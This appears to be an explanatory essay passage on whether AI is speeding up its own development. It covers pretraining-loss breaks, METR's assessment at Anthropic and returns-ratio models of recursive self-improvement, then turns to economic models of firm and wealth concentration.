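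Time horizons have their own distortion, the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. This stretch could explain some of the break in 2024, because GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes and o3's was well past the stretch by April 2025. It can't explain why horizons kept doubling in under four months once they were well past 30 minutes, and it doesn't directly affect ECI, which doesn't use human task times.

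If the scoring formula alone had produced the speed-up, an index built on WeirdML with nearly the same formula might have sped up too. Its trend stayed straight, but its record was too short to be conclusive.

### A break in pretraining loss

A measure that doesn't use benchmarks, such as pretraining loss, would be a better check. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, which produces a base model, and only later use reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text that it hasn't seen, so a lower loss is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. The analyst looks up the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. If the probabilities are 0.5,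 0.8 and 0.9, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and the loss is 0.34. Researchers also call this log-perplexity.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined lines to these losses and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by 0.12, while three years at the old rate lower it by 0.07. The speed-up is surprising because loss usually falls by less each time developers multiply the computing power used for training.

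The steep line after the February break rests on few models, at least two and at most eight of the 13. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out before the break, GPT-5.3 at about the same time, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 after it. Cotra and Denain left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit. METR has since widened its estimate of the speed-up to between four and ten times, depending on how the analyst fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

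The models also differ in size. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than a year later. An analyst who tracked only the best loss to date would see a sharp improvement with GPT-4.5 and then a long pause. The date and magnitude of the break therefore depend partly on which model sizes OpenAI chose to train.

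Mowshowitz also describes concerns about the measurements. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the early line would look too flat and the speed-up too large.

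Testing on code could favour recent models, which train on more of it. Ivanov checked this with 19 open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Measuring loss on code, web text or a mixture of other material made little difference to the results.

### Capability and loss sped up at different times

Loss barely changed at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while ECI sped up. In early 2026 loss began to fall quickly, but Techkoll reports no break in ECI or MCI at that time. Loss and benchmark scores therefore seem to measure different things, since otherwise their trends should have changed together.

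Part of the explanation is that loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Ivanov estimated that, at the same loss, an open model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on ECI, about half the 13.3 points the best open models gained each year.

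That explains a speed-up in ECI without one in loss, but not the reverse. In an unfinished note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning. OpenAI's models have shifted between this skill and better prediction over time, so faster gains in one may have offset slower gains in the other. METR presents this as a hypothesis, which would be easier to test if OpenAI published scores for the same models with a fixed limit on output.

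### Delayed work or faster research

Even a real break in loss needn't mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated gains together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then use computing power it had not been able to use well before. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would be long enough for a large training run, which outsiders estimate takes three to four months. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this account, but considers it the explanation that any alternative must improve on.

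On this reading, the steep line includes progress made in earlier years. Loss fell by an average of about 0.047 a year over the roughly four years since GPT-3.5, which is about twice the early rate rather than seven times it.

Anthropic had no such pause, so its loss curve, published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), provides a comparison. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. That fits gw's account of OpenAI, but delayed work there doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss would also fall faster, so a cause common to both companies remains possible. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their levels and slopes aren't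 directly comparable.

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's loss plotted against the computing power used in training instead of the date. If the new models lay on the same curve as the old ones, extra computing power would explain the break. If they had a lower loss for the same computing power, better methods must have contributed, though those methods could still have come from two years of human research. To rule that out, OpenAI would have to show when its researchers found each improvement and how much of the work AI did.

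Later models will also help distinguish the two explanations. If faster research caused the break, loss should keep falling by at least 0.156 a year. If a backlog of delayed work caused it, the rate should drop once the backlog runs out, perhaps towards the four-year average, and after a year the two paths would be about 0.11 apart. OpenAI's unreleased model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, but one more model so soon after the break is compatible with both explanations. With a new base model about every four months, a year would add only three data points.

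## Testing whether AI is speeding up its own development

The question behind the dispute over OpenAI's loss arises whenever AI progress gets faster. The speedup may come from a one-off gain, such as a larger model or a new way of training, or from the start of a feedback loop in which each AI system helps to build a better one. Both bend the progress curve upwards, so to tell them apart, researchers have to look at when each company sped up and how much research effort went into the gains.

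### One surplus, two slopes

In the system card (technical report) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, Anthropic tested for a break in the trend of AECI, its version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6 from February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

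Most of that difference comes from spreading the same gain above the trend over a shorter period. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend, which is about five months of progress at the old pace. That surplus adds about 16 points a year to the slope if it is spread over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5, and 35 if it is spread over the two months since Opus 4.6. Moving the break closer to the surprising score always makes the speed-up look bigger.

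The steeper line is also much less certain. If each score has an error of one point, the standard error of the slope is about 4 points a year for three readings over four and a half months. For two readings two months apart, it is about 8 points a year, more than half of the old slope.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored 1.0 point above the old line, within the error of the historical trend. Anthropic left it out of the slope calculation because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so did not advance the frontier. With so few readings, that choice has a large effect on the slope. If the new line starts from the old trend at the date of Opus 4.6, its slope is about 3.6 times the old one when only Mythos Preview counts, and 2.3 times when Opus 4.7 counts too.

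Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier, larger than the Opus models, and a move to a larger size can raise scores once without changing the pace of later progress. Although the slope was the steepest in its record, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to AI improving AI. The people involved said in interviews with the company that the AI models available at the time had not helped much, but Anthropic couldn't publish the details.

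### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR used the company's internal data to try to determine whether AI was speeding up its own development. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free computing for the analysis.

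*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR had scores for unreleased models but did not try the models itself. METR could date each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. This adds data points to a very short record and removes the delay between finishing a model and releasing it.

METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If so, Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1, which is almost no speed-up, to 2.9, so the choice of analysis matters more than the noise that the interval covers. Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, and that a true figure near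 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The industry's record before October 2025 may also have already contained a speed-up, since OpenAI's reasoning models had made the whole frontier steeper in 2024. A steeper baseline makes a later speed-up look smaller.

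METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If AI supplies 80 percent of the extra pace, Anthropic without AI would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, but thought that causes other than AI had probably influenced its start in late 2025. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

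Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other AI developers. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, one named hiring as the biggest factor and another named it as one of the two biggest. The explanation one researcher favoured is also redacted, except for a label marking it as a factor other than AI.

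METR disclosed facts about the process that affect how far to trust the result. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies later if it criticised redactions.

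Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The two estimates are not independent, since both rely on Anthropic's data.

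### A step, a slope, or both

Readers had only the published chart of scores, and several asked whether it showed a faster pace. If Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, later models should stay about 6 points above the old trend. If the slope has nearly doubled since October 2025, from about 15 points a year to 29, the gap should be about 7 points in April 2026 and 14 in October. The two explanations were almost indistinguishable in April, but the later models' scores distinguish them.

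In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump followed by progress at the old pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Adding the latest of these raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws the chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and finds that it also fits well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one, so part of the apparent doubling in pace may be a one-time gain. dprkay tentatively thinks Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. That would be stronger evidence for a feedback loop than a pace that doubled once and then held steady, because the pace would still be rising.

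Timing gives another test of the loop, because researchers must learn to use a better model and train a successor before its help shows up in scores. dprkay guesses that better pretraining methods take three to six months to show up. If so, Mythos Preview could not have helped with Opus 4.7 or caused a speed-up that began around October 2025. When dprkay allowed ten weeks for Mythos Preview's help to take effect, the slope after that point was 1.69 times the earlier slope.

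The chart also has fewer independent data points than it seems to. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay infers that the matching models are versions of the same underlying model. Their scores differ by less than 2 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace. The Opus models have recently improved by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. At those rates Opus would soon overtake Mythos, so at least one of the rates can't last. The Opus models may be catching up by learning from the larger model's output, which would be a temporary gain.

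### Two companies, one speed-up each

nostalgebraist, who traced the 2024 break to OpenAI and the late-2025 break to Anthropic, uses those dates as an argument against the loop. If Anthropic's doubling of pace had come on top of OpenAI's, the frontier would now be moving about four times as fast as it originally did, and it isn't. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 break, because agents were not good enough then, and large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either break, so the same doubling would be enough to carry it into the lead.

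METR already concedes some of this, since it thinks other causes influenced the start of the speed-up. The disagreement is about what has sustained the pace since then, and most of the evidence on that is redacted.

Growth in the combined revenue of several companies can also accelerate when no single company's growth does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes this effect in the revenue of frontier AI companies, which grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and 8 times on an annualized basis in early 2026. OpenAI was growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one firm with sales of 90 grows 3.5 times a year and another with sales of 10 grows 10 times a year. Their combined sales grow 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 times in the second and 6.6 times in the third, although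 each firm's growth rate stays the same.

If coding agents doubled Anthropic's pace, a competitor with agents nearly as good should have sped up too. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's published research data count against METR's conclusion for this reason. OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of AI about tenfold since July, and code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Experiments need computing power, which may have limited OpenAI's research even as coding sped up. OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling faster since February, which may point to a speedup, though gw attributes that to a backlog.

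Google DeepMind published evidence against a self-improvement loop in October 2026, when it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

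At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, gave a different impression. In an interview covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. His statement and the October report's can both be true if AI's help began to matter only in the autumn, or if it replaced human effort without raising the overall pace. Only the October report included a measured trend.

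### How much faster the researchers would have to work

An analyst can ask how much AI would have to help researchers to produce an apparent speed-up in progress, and then look for signs of that much help. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards in this way from METR's estimate. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

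Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress, perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast given the uncertainty about AI's share. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive.

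Even that isn't enough to hold the pace, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The human workforce grows at about its old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing. Cotra therefore puts the present uplift at roughly 10 times, as if every researcher had ten working days for each actual day. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

This figure depends heavily on the square root. If labour mattered more to discovery, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, speeding discovery up 2 to 3 times would take an uplift of only 2.7 to 4.8. With an exponent of 0.3, it would take 10 to 39. Anthropic's April estimate implies an even lower exponent, about 0.19 for overall progress. Its staff reported an uplift of about 4 then, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would need roughly ten times as much. With that exponent, an uplift of 12 would speed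 overall progress up by only 1.6 times.

Direct evidence on the uplift is weak. The April figure came from an informal, opt-in poll answered by 130 employees, and its wording gave an uplift of 1.25 as an example, which may have influenced the answers. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that earlier METR research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. At the time, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defined a fourfold uplift strictly, as the company being indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having all its technical staff work four times as fast without them, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely.

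Counting lines of code avoids relying on people's own estimates of their productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers contributed 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Under that assumption, several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work all implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling, and the result depends on the quality of the code, which a line count doesn't measure.

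According to the subtitle of Cotra's article, a naive projection reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Faster research produces better models, which speed up research further. But a large uplift today doesn't establish that the next improvement will come sooner than the last. That depends on how quickly the work gets harder.

### The returns ratio

Economists have an equation for that race. Ord sets out the version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

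dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here, A is the efficiency of AI software, L is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much of any extra labour turns into extra progress. It is at most 1, and is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed workforce, A can't sustain even exponential growth, because each improvement slows the next.

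AI changes this because software efficiency supplies labour. If AI does all the research, and efficiency doubles on a fixed stock of computers, twice as many AI researchers can run. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = constant · A^(1+λ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ through extra labour and divides it by 2^β because ideas are harder. The first effect wins if λ is larger than β. That is the same as saying that the returns ratio

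r = λ/β

is above 1. (This r is a different quantity from the exponent r in the earlier growth equations, which here equals 1 + λ − β.) When r is above 1 every doubling comes sooner than the one before, when r is 1 growth is exponential, and when r is below 1 growth slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

Chan and colleagues put r at about 1.39, with an interval of roughly 0.73 to 2.09. The table shows what those values would mean if β were 0.4, the first doubling took six months and AI did all the research with a fixed amount of computing power:

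| Returns ratio r | Time for ten doublings | Length of the eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 86 months | 12.7 months |
| 1.00 | 60 months | 6 months |
| 1.39 | 39 months | 2 months |
| 2.09 | 22 months | 9 days |

The interval therefore includes both a loop that slows down and one that would produce a thousandfold gain in under two years. If the errors are normally distributed, this interval implies roughly a one in seven chance that r is below 1.

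Analysts estimate r from the years when people did the research. If efficiency grew at a steady rate in those years, the extra labour must have exactly offset the growing difficulty, so r equals the log growth rate of efficiency divided by the log growth rate of research input. For example, if efficiency tripled every year while the number of researchers doubled, r would be ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.58.

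But researchers also used a growing amount of computing power for experiments. Suppose it quadrupled every year and mattered as much as labour. Total research input then grew by a factor of 2.8 each year, and r falls to 1.06. In a loop that runs on a fixed stock of computers, only the labour half of the input grows, which halves r to 0.53. The same invented history implies an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how the analyst counts computing power.

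The equation also supports Cotra's point about a fixed amount of help. If r is 1.39, β is 0.4 and the human workforce doubles every year, a fixed uplift of 3.5 would at first double the pace of software progress, but the pace would fall to 1.5 times the old one after a year and 1.3 times after two. Keeping the pace doubled would require an uplift of 7 after a year. If a company's progress stays twice as fast for a long time with no other cause, the help from AI must be growing.

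### Three links in the loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that readers drew from METR's assessment. Davidson thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than those readers had expected, and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power.

The feedback loop has three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Each link's strength is the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates if the three strengths multiply to more than 1. In the example of a fixed stock of computers, the strengths are 1, 0.5 and 1.06, which multiply to 0.53.

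In that example, the link from better AI to labour was exactly 1 because A measured only efficiency. AI systems can also become more intelligent, so Ord regards an efficiency model as something of a lower bound. Davidson thinks the link is much stronger than it had seemed, since a moderate rise in capability recently brought a large rise in useful labour. If the link were 2, the product in the example would be 1.06, just enough for acceleration.

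Computing power could hold progress back by limiting how much extra labour adds to total effort. If this bottleneck were strong, faster researchers would barely matter while compute grew at its old rate. Davidson thinks that a doubling from labour alone rules out a bottleneck this strong, but that one might still appear later, and had always considered that version more plausible. The levelling off of experiments at OpenAI is what a later bottleneck would look like in its early stages.

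If AI didn't cause the faster progress, research must have become more productive, for example through reinforcement learning. That would mean the link from research effort to better AI is stronger than previously thought. So nostalgebraist's objection weakens the case that a loop is already running but slightly strengthens the case that one could run later. Davidson considers the evidence far from overwhelming and thinks it could still go either way. Even without a self-sustaining loop, Davidson expects full automation to make progress 2 to 3 times as fast.

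### The time for one turn

Even when the returns ratio is above 1, the loop's speed depends on how long each turn takes, which Ord calls the generation time, by analogy with the spread of diseases. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, better pretraining takes months, and rewriting the software around a model may take seconds. The quick loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of gains soon.

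Ord models capability as rising in steps, each with its own duration, and proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if the durations shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Larger gains can't make up for durations that shrink too slowly. If the nth step takes 1/n of a year, capability stays finite at every date, even if each step multiplies it enormously. If the durations shrink only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, tiny gains of 1/n per step are enough.

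In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in which AI researchers run on the chips they design. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, chips are 512 times as fast after five years, and from then on their speed grows only exponentially, 16-fold each year.

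Ord thinks a lower limit of this kind is likely and that an explosion would therefore go through phases. Growth would be exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI shortened each turn, become exponential again at machine speed and finally level off. On a log scale, a record that ran from the human phase to the machine phase would look like two straight lines with a break between them. A one-off change of training method produces the same pattern.

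If METR is right that AI can't yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training, Anthropic has not reached the machine phase, and a loop that is still strengthening should keep making the trend line steeper. Suppose AECI's slope rose from 29 points a year to 43. With one new model a month, errors of 2 points and one false alarm every 100 months, the delay formula for a change of slope gives a detection time of about four months. Detection would take longer in practice, because Anthropic has only a year of models from which to estimate the present slope.

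The choice of measure also matters, because it can make the same progress look steady or explosive. A chess rating rises in a straight line when the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially, and the capabilities index is similar. dprkay points out that a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, and several straight lines, each steeper than the last, correspond to faster-than-exponential growth. METR's time horizon could even reach infinity without the model being as intelligent as a person, if the model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. Ord shows that faster-than-exponential growth can disappear on a logarithmic scale, but growth that reaches infinity at a finite date remains.

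Generation time is easier to define than intelligence, and companies know when each training run began and what its results fed into. Ord suggests that governments require leading developers to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning. A steady fall would show that the feedback loop was getting faster, even if the returns ratio was still too uncertain to tell whether the loop could sustain itself. Faster development would matter even if the growth curve never changed shape, because a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-paced progress into each year.

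## Economic concentration: do the leaders' gains persist?

A company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull steadily away from its rivals. But sales and wealth can concentrate in a few hands even when the leaders have no advantage, so a rising share at the top is weak evidence that gains produce further gains.

### Concentration by luck alone

In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size. Under Gibrat's law, a giant and a corner shop have the same chance of growing by 10 percent in a year. On a log scale, every year adds a random shock to each firm's size, and past shocks never fade, so φ is 1. If a large group of firms starts out equal and the yearly shocks are independent with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of log size after T years is

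s = σ·√T

The largest 1 percent of firms then account for a share Φ(s − 2.33) of total sales, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table uses σ = 0.20. Its last two columns assume that firms drift slightly back towards the average, perhaps because rivals copy their successes, so the variance of log size levels off at σ²/(1 − φ²).

| Years | Top 1% share, random growth (φ = 1) | φ = 0.98 | φ = 0.95 |
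|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| 25 | 9.2% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| 50 | 18% | 8.2% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 37% | 9.2% | 4.6% |

If firms lose 2 percent of their log distance from the average each year (a φ of 0.98), the top share levels off at about 9 percent, whereas without that loss it keeps climbing towards 100 percent. But after ten years the shares are so close that errors in the data could easily hide the difference.

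Concentration can also rise while the leaders keep changing. Suppose a firm is 22 percent larger than its rival, a log lead of 0.20, and the log size of each firm is subject to independent yearly shocks with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.20. The rival has a 38 percent chance of being ahead after five years. An analyst has to track individual firms to find out whether particular leaders last.

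Real economies have forces that limit the spread. *The Dynamics of Inequality* (Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues, 2016), a study of American incomes, considers two: workers retire and younger ones on lower pay replace them, or incomes can't fall below some floor. These forces act slowly. With a working life of 30 years, the distribution approaches its final shape with a half-life of about 20 years. The highest incomes take longer, with half-lives of up to 100 years. Larger income shocks from 1973 onwards raised the top share in the model far more slowly than it rose in reality.

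They concluded that random growth alone couldn't explain the rise and proposed two additions. Growth rates might rise with income, so that gains produce further gains. Or some people, such as unusually skilled entrepreneurs, might have a period of fast growth whatever their income and lose that advantage when the period ends. The economist Erzo Luttmer made a similar point about companies, saying that under Gibrat's law the largest firms would be about 750 years old. A large young company must have had more than ordinary luck, but its size doesn't show that its advantage will last.

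### Wealth pulled towards the average or pushed away

Berman, Peters and Adamou (2016), in *Far from equilibrium*, added a pull towards the average to random growth and estimated its strength for American wealth. In their model, a person's wealth x changes by

dx = x·(μ dt + σ dW) − τ·(x − x̄) dt

where μ is the average growth rate, dW is a random shock that differs from person to person, x̄ is average wealth and τ is the reallocation rate. Suppose average wealth is $500,000 and τ is 0.02 a year. Somebody with $5 million pays $100,000 into a common pot and receives an equal share of $10,000, while somebody with $50,000 pays $1,000 and receives the same $10,000. If τ is −0.02 the flows reverse, so the richer person gains $90,000 and the poorer one loses $9,000.

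When τ is positive, the distribution of wealth relative to the average becomes stable. *Ergodicity breaking in wealth dynamics* (Stojkoski and Karbevski, 2021) gives the exponent of its upper tail as 1 + 2τ/σ². With σ at 0.16 and τ at 0.02, the exponent is 2.6, and the number of people above a high level of wealth falls by a factor of 5.9 each time that level doubles. With τ at 0.005, the factor is only 2.6, so there are many more very rich people. When τ is zero, wealth follows Gibrat's law and inequality grows without limit. When τ is negative, the gap between rich and poor grows exponentially and the poorest fall further into debt.

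Berman and his co-authors used estimates of American wealth shares from 1917 to 2012. They took μ to be 2.1 percent a year, estimated σ from the volatility of the Dow Jones share index, and simulated a million people. For each year, they found the τ that best reproduced the change in the share of the richest, then smoothed the results with a ten-year moving average. Smoothed τ was negative during the stock market boom of the 1920s and positive under the New Deal's social programmes. It turned negative again in the mid-1980s and stayed negative until the data ended. The results were similar for the top 10 percent, the top 0.01 percent and other measures of inequality.

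Peters and his colleagues had expected τ to be positive. He recalls in *Wealth* that when many simulated people ended up with negative wealth, the team first looked for a mistake in the code.

Even when τ was positive, wealth moved towards a stable distribution very slowly. In the model, the variance of relative wealth approaches its final value at a rate of 2τ − σ². With σ at 0.14 and τ at 0.02, the highest smoothed value in the record, that rate is 0.0204 a year. The remaining distance shrinks by 63 percent every 49 years, close to the roughly 50 years the researchers reported. If τ is below σ²/2 (about 0.01 here), the variance has no final value. Berman, Peters and Adamou (2021), in the journal version, *Wealth Inequality and the Ergodic Hypothesis*, concluded that inequality changes because the distribution is unstable over the periods that matter, with or without outside shocks.

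### Criticisms of the wealth estimates

The estimate of τ can be negative even if no money flows from poor to rich, because everybody in the model has the same expected growth, and anything else that lets the rich pull ahead also lowers the estimate. Peters acknowledges that the model treats differences in skill and earning power as random, and describes τ as a summary of everything that random growth leaves out. Adding observed earnings to the model made τ more negative until about 2000 and left later values unchanged.

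The estimate of σ is also questionable. When the Dow rises, all its shareholders get richer together, but only shocks that differ between people make their wealth diverge. Berman and colleagues found that any fixed σ between 0.1 and 0.2 gave similar results. But people whose wealth is mostly in one business may face much larger shocks, and if many rich people do, luck explains more of the rise in inequality and τ need not be so negative.

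The model also can't describe a permanent state when τ is negative. Stojkoski and Karbevski prove that average wealth in any finite population then eventually swings between positive and negative values. A negative τ may describe a few decades, but something outside the model has to change before those swings begin.

*Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution* (Blanchet, 2022) explains the American rise differently, using data from 1962 onwards. The top 1 percent's share has grown since the 1980s mainly because the rich saved more, and to a lesser extent because of higher returns (mostly capital gains) and more unequal earnings. Blanchet also estimates that people with the same wealth save very different amounts, so many move up and down the ranking. With this mobility, the distribution can change as fast as the data show and still eventually stabilise. The rise in the top share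 therefore fits both a distribution that will stabilise and one that won't.

Italian data point towards divergence, at least among the very rich. Astuti (2024), in *Who is in equilibrium?*, used a Bank of Italy household survey from 2000 to 2020 and Forbes lists of Italian billionaires. A stable wealth distribution can exist if the richest people, on average, spend a larger share of their wealth than they earn on it. For average wealth to be finite as well, their spending must exceed their returns by more than half the variance of those returns. For example, if the richest earn 3 percent a year in logs and spend 4 percent, they meet the first condition. But if their yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 percent, half the variance is 2 percentage points, so their 1-point gap is too small to meet the second.

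Astuti found that average wealth in Italy has no finite limit, so inequality will keep growing unless saving or returns change. The findings agree with those from Blanchet's method for most of the population but differ sharply for the richest, whom surveys rarely reach. Even with parameters chosen to allow a stable result, wealth took much longer to settle than the usual time between economic shocks.

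*Unraveling the Ergodic Assumption* (Schulte, 2023), a preliminary study, applies the reallocation model to France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. It finds that wealth in all four has been diverging since the 1980s, and that in earlier periods convergence would often have taken more than a century. The four results aren't independent checks on the model, because any fault in it would affect them all.

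Bouchaud and Farmer take a middle position in *Self-fulfilling prophecies, quasi-non-ergodicity and wealth inequality*, arguing that wealth would settle in principle, but so slowly that the final state hardly matters. In their model, people with different beliefs about the future trade with each other, which leads to large and lasting inequality. A later comment, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality* (2026), finds that the formula they used to support a tail exponent of 1.4 gives about 1.04 at their own settings, and that their inequality figures don't describe how wealth is divided between people at a given date.

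### How long abnormal profits last

Company profits come with longer records than AI revenue. In 1977 and 1986 the economist Dennis Mueller published studies of whether American companies with unusually high profits kept them. Most later researchers have used a version of Mueller's method. They subtract the average profit rate from each firm's own rate every year and fit

π(t) = α + φ·π(t−1) + noise

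where π is the firm's deviation from the average. Without new shocks, the deviation would settle at α/(1 − φ). Suppose φ is 0.4, α is 3 percentage points and a firm now earns 20 points more than average. Its deviation over the next three years would be 11, 7.4 and 6.0 points, and would settle at 5. Three quarters of its abnormal profit disappears, most of it within two years, and a quarter lasts.

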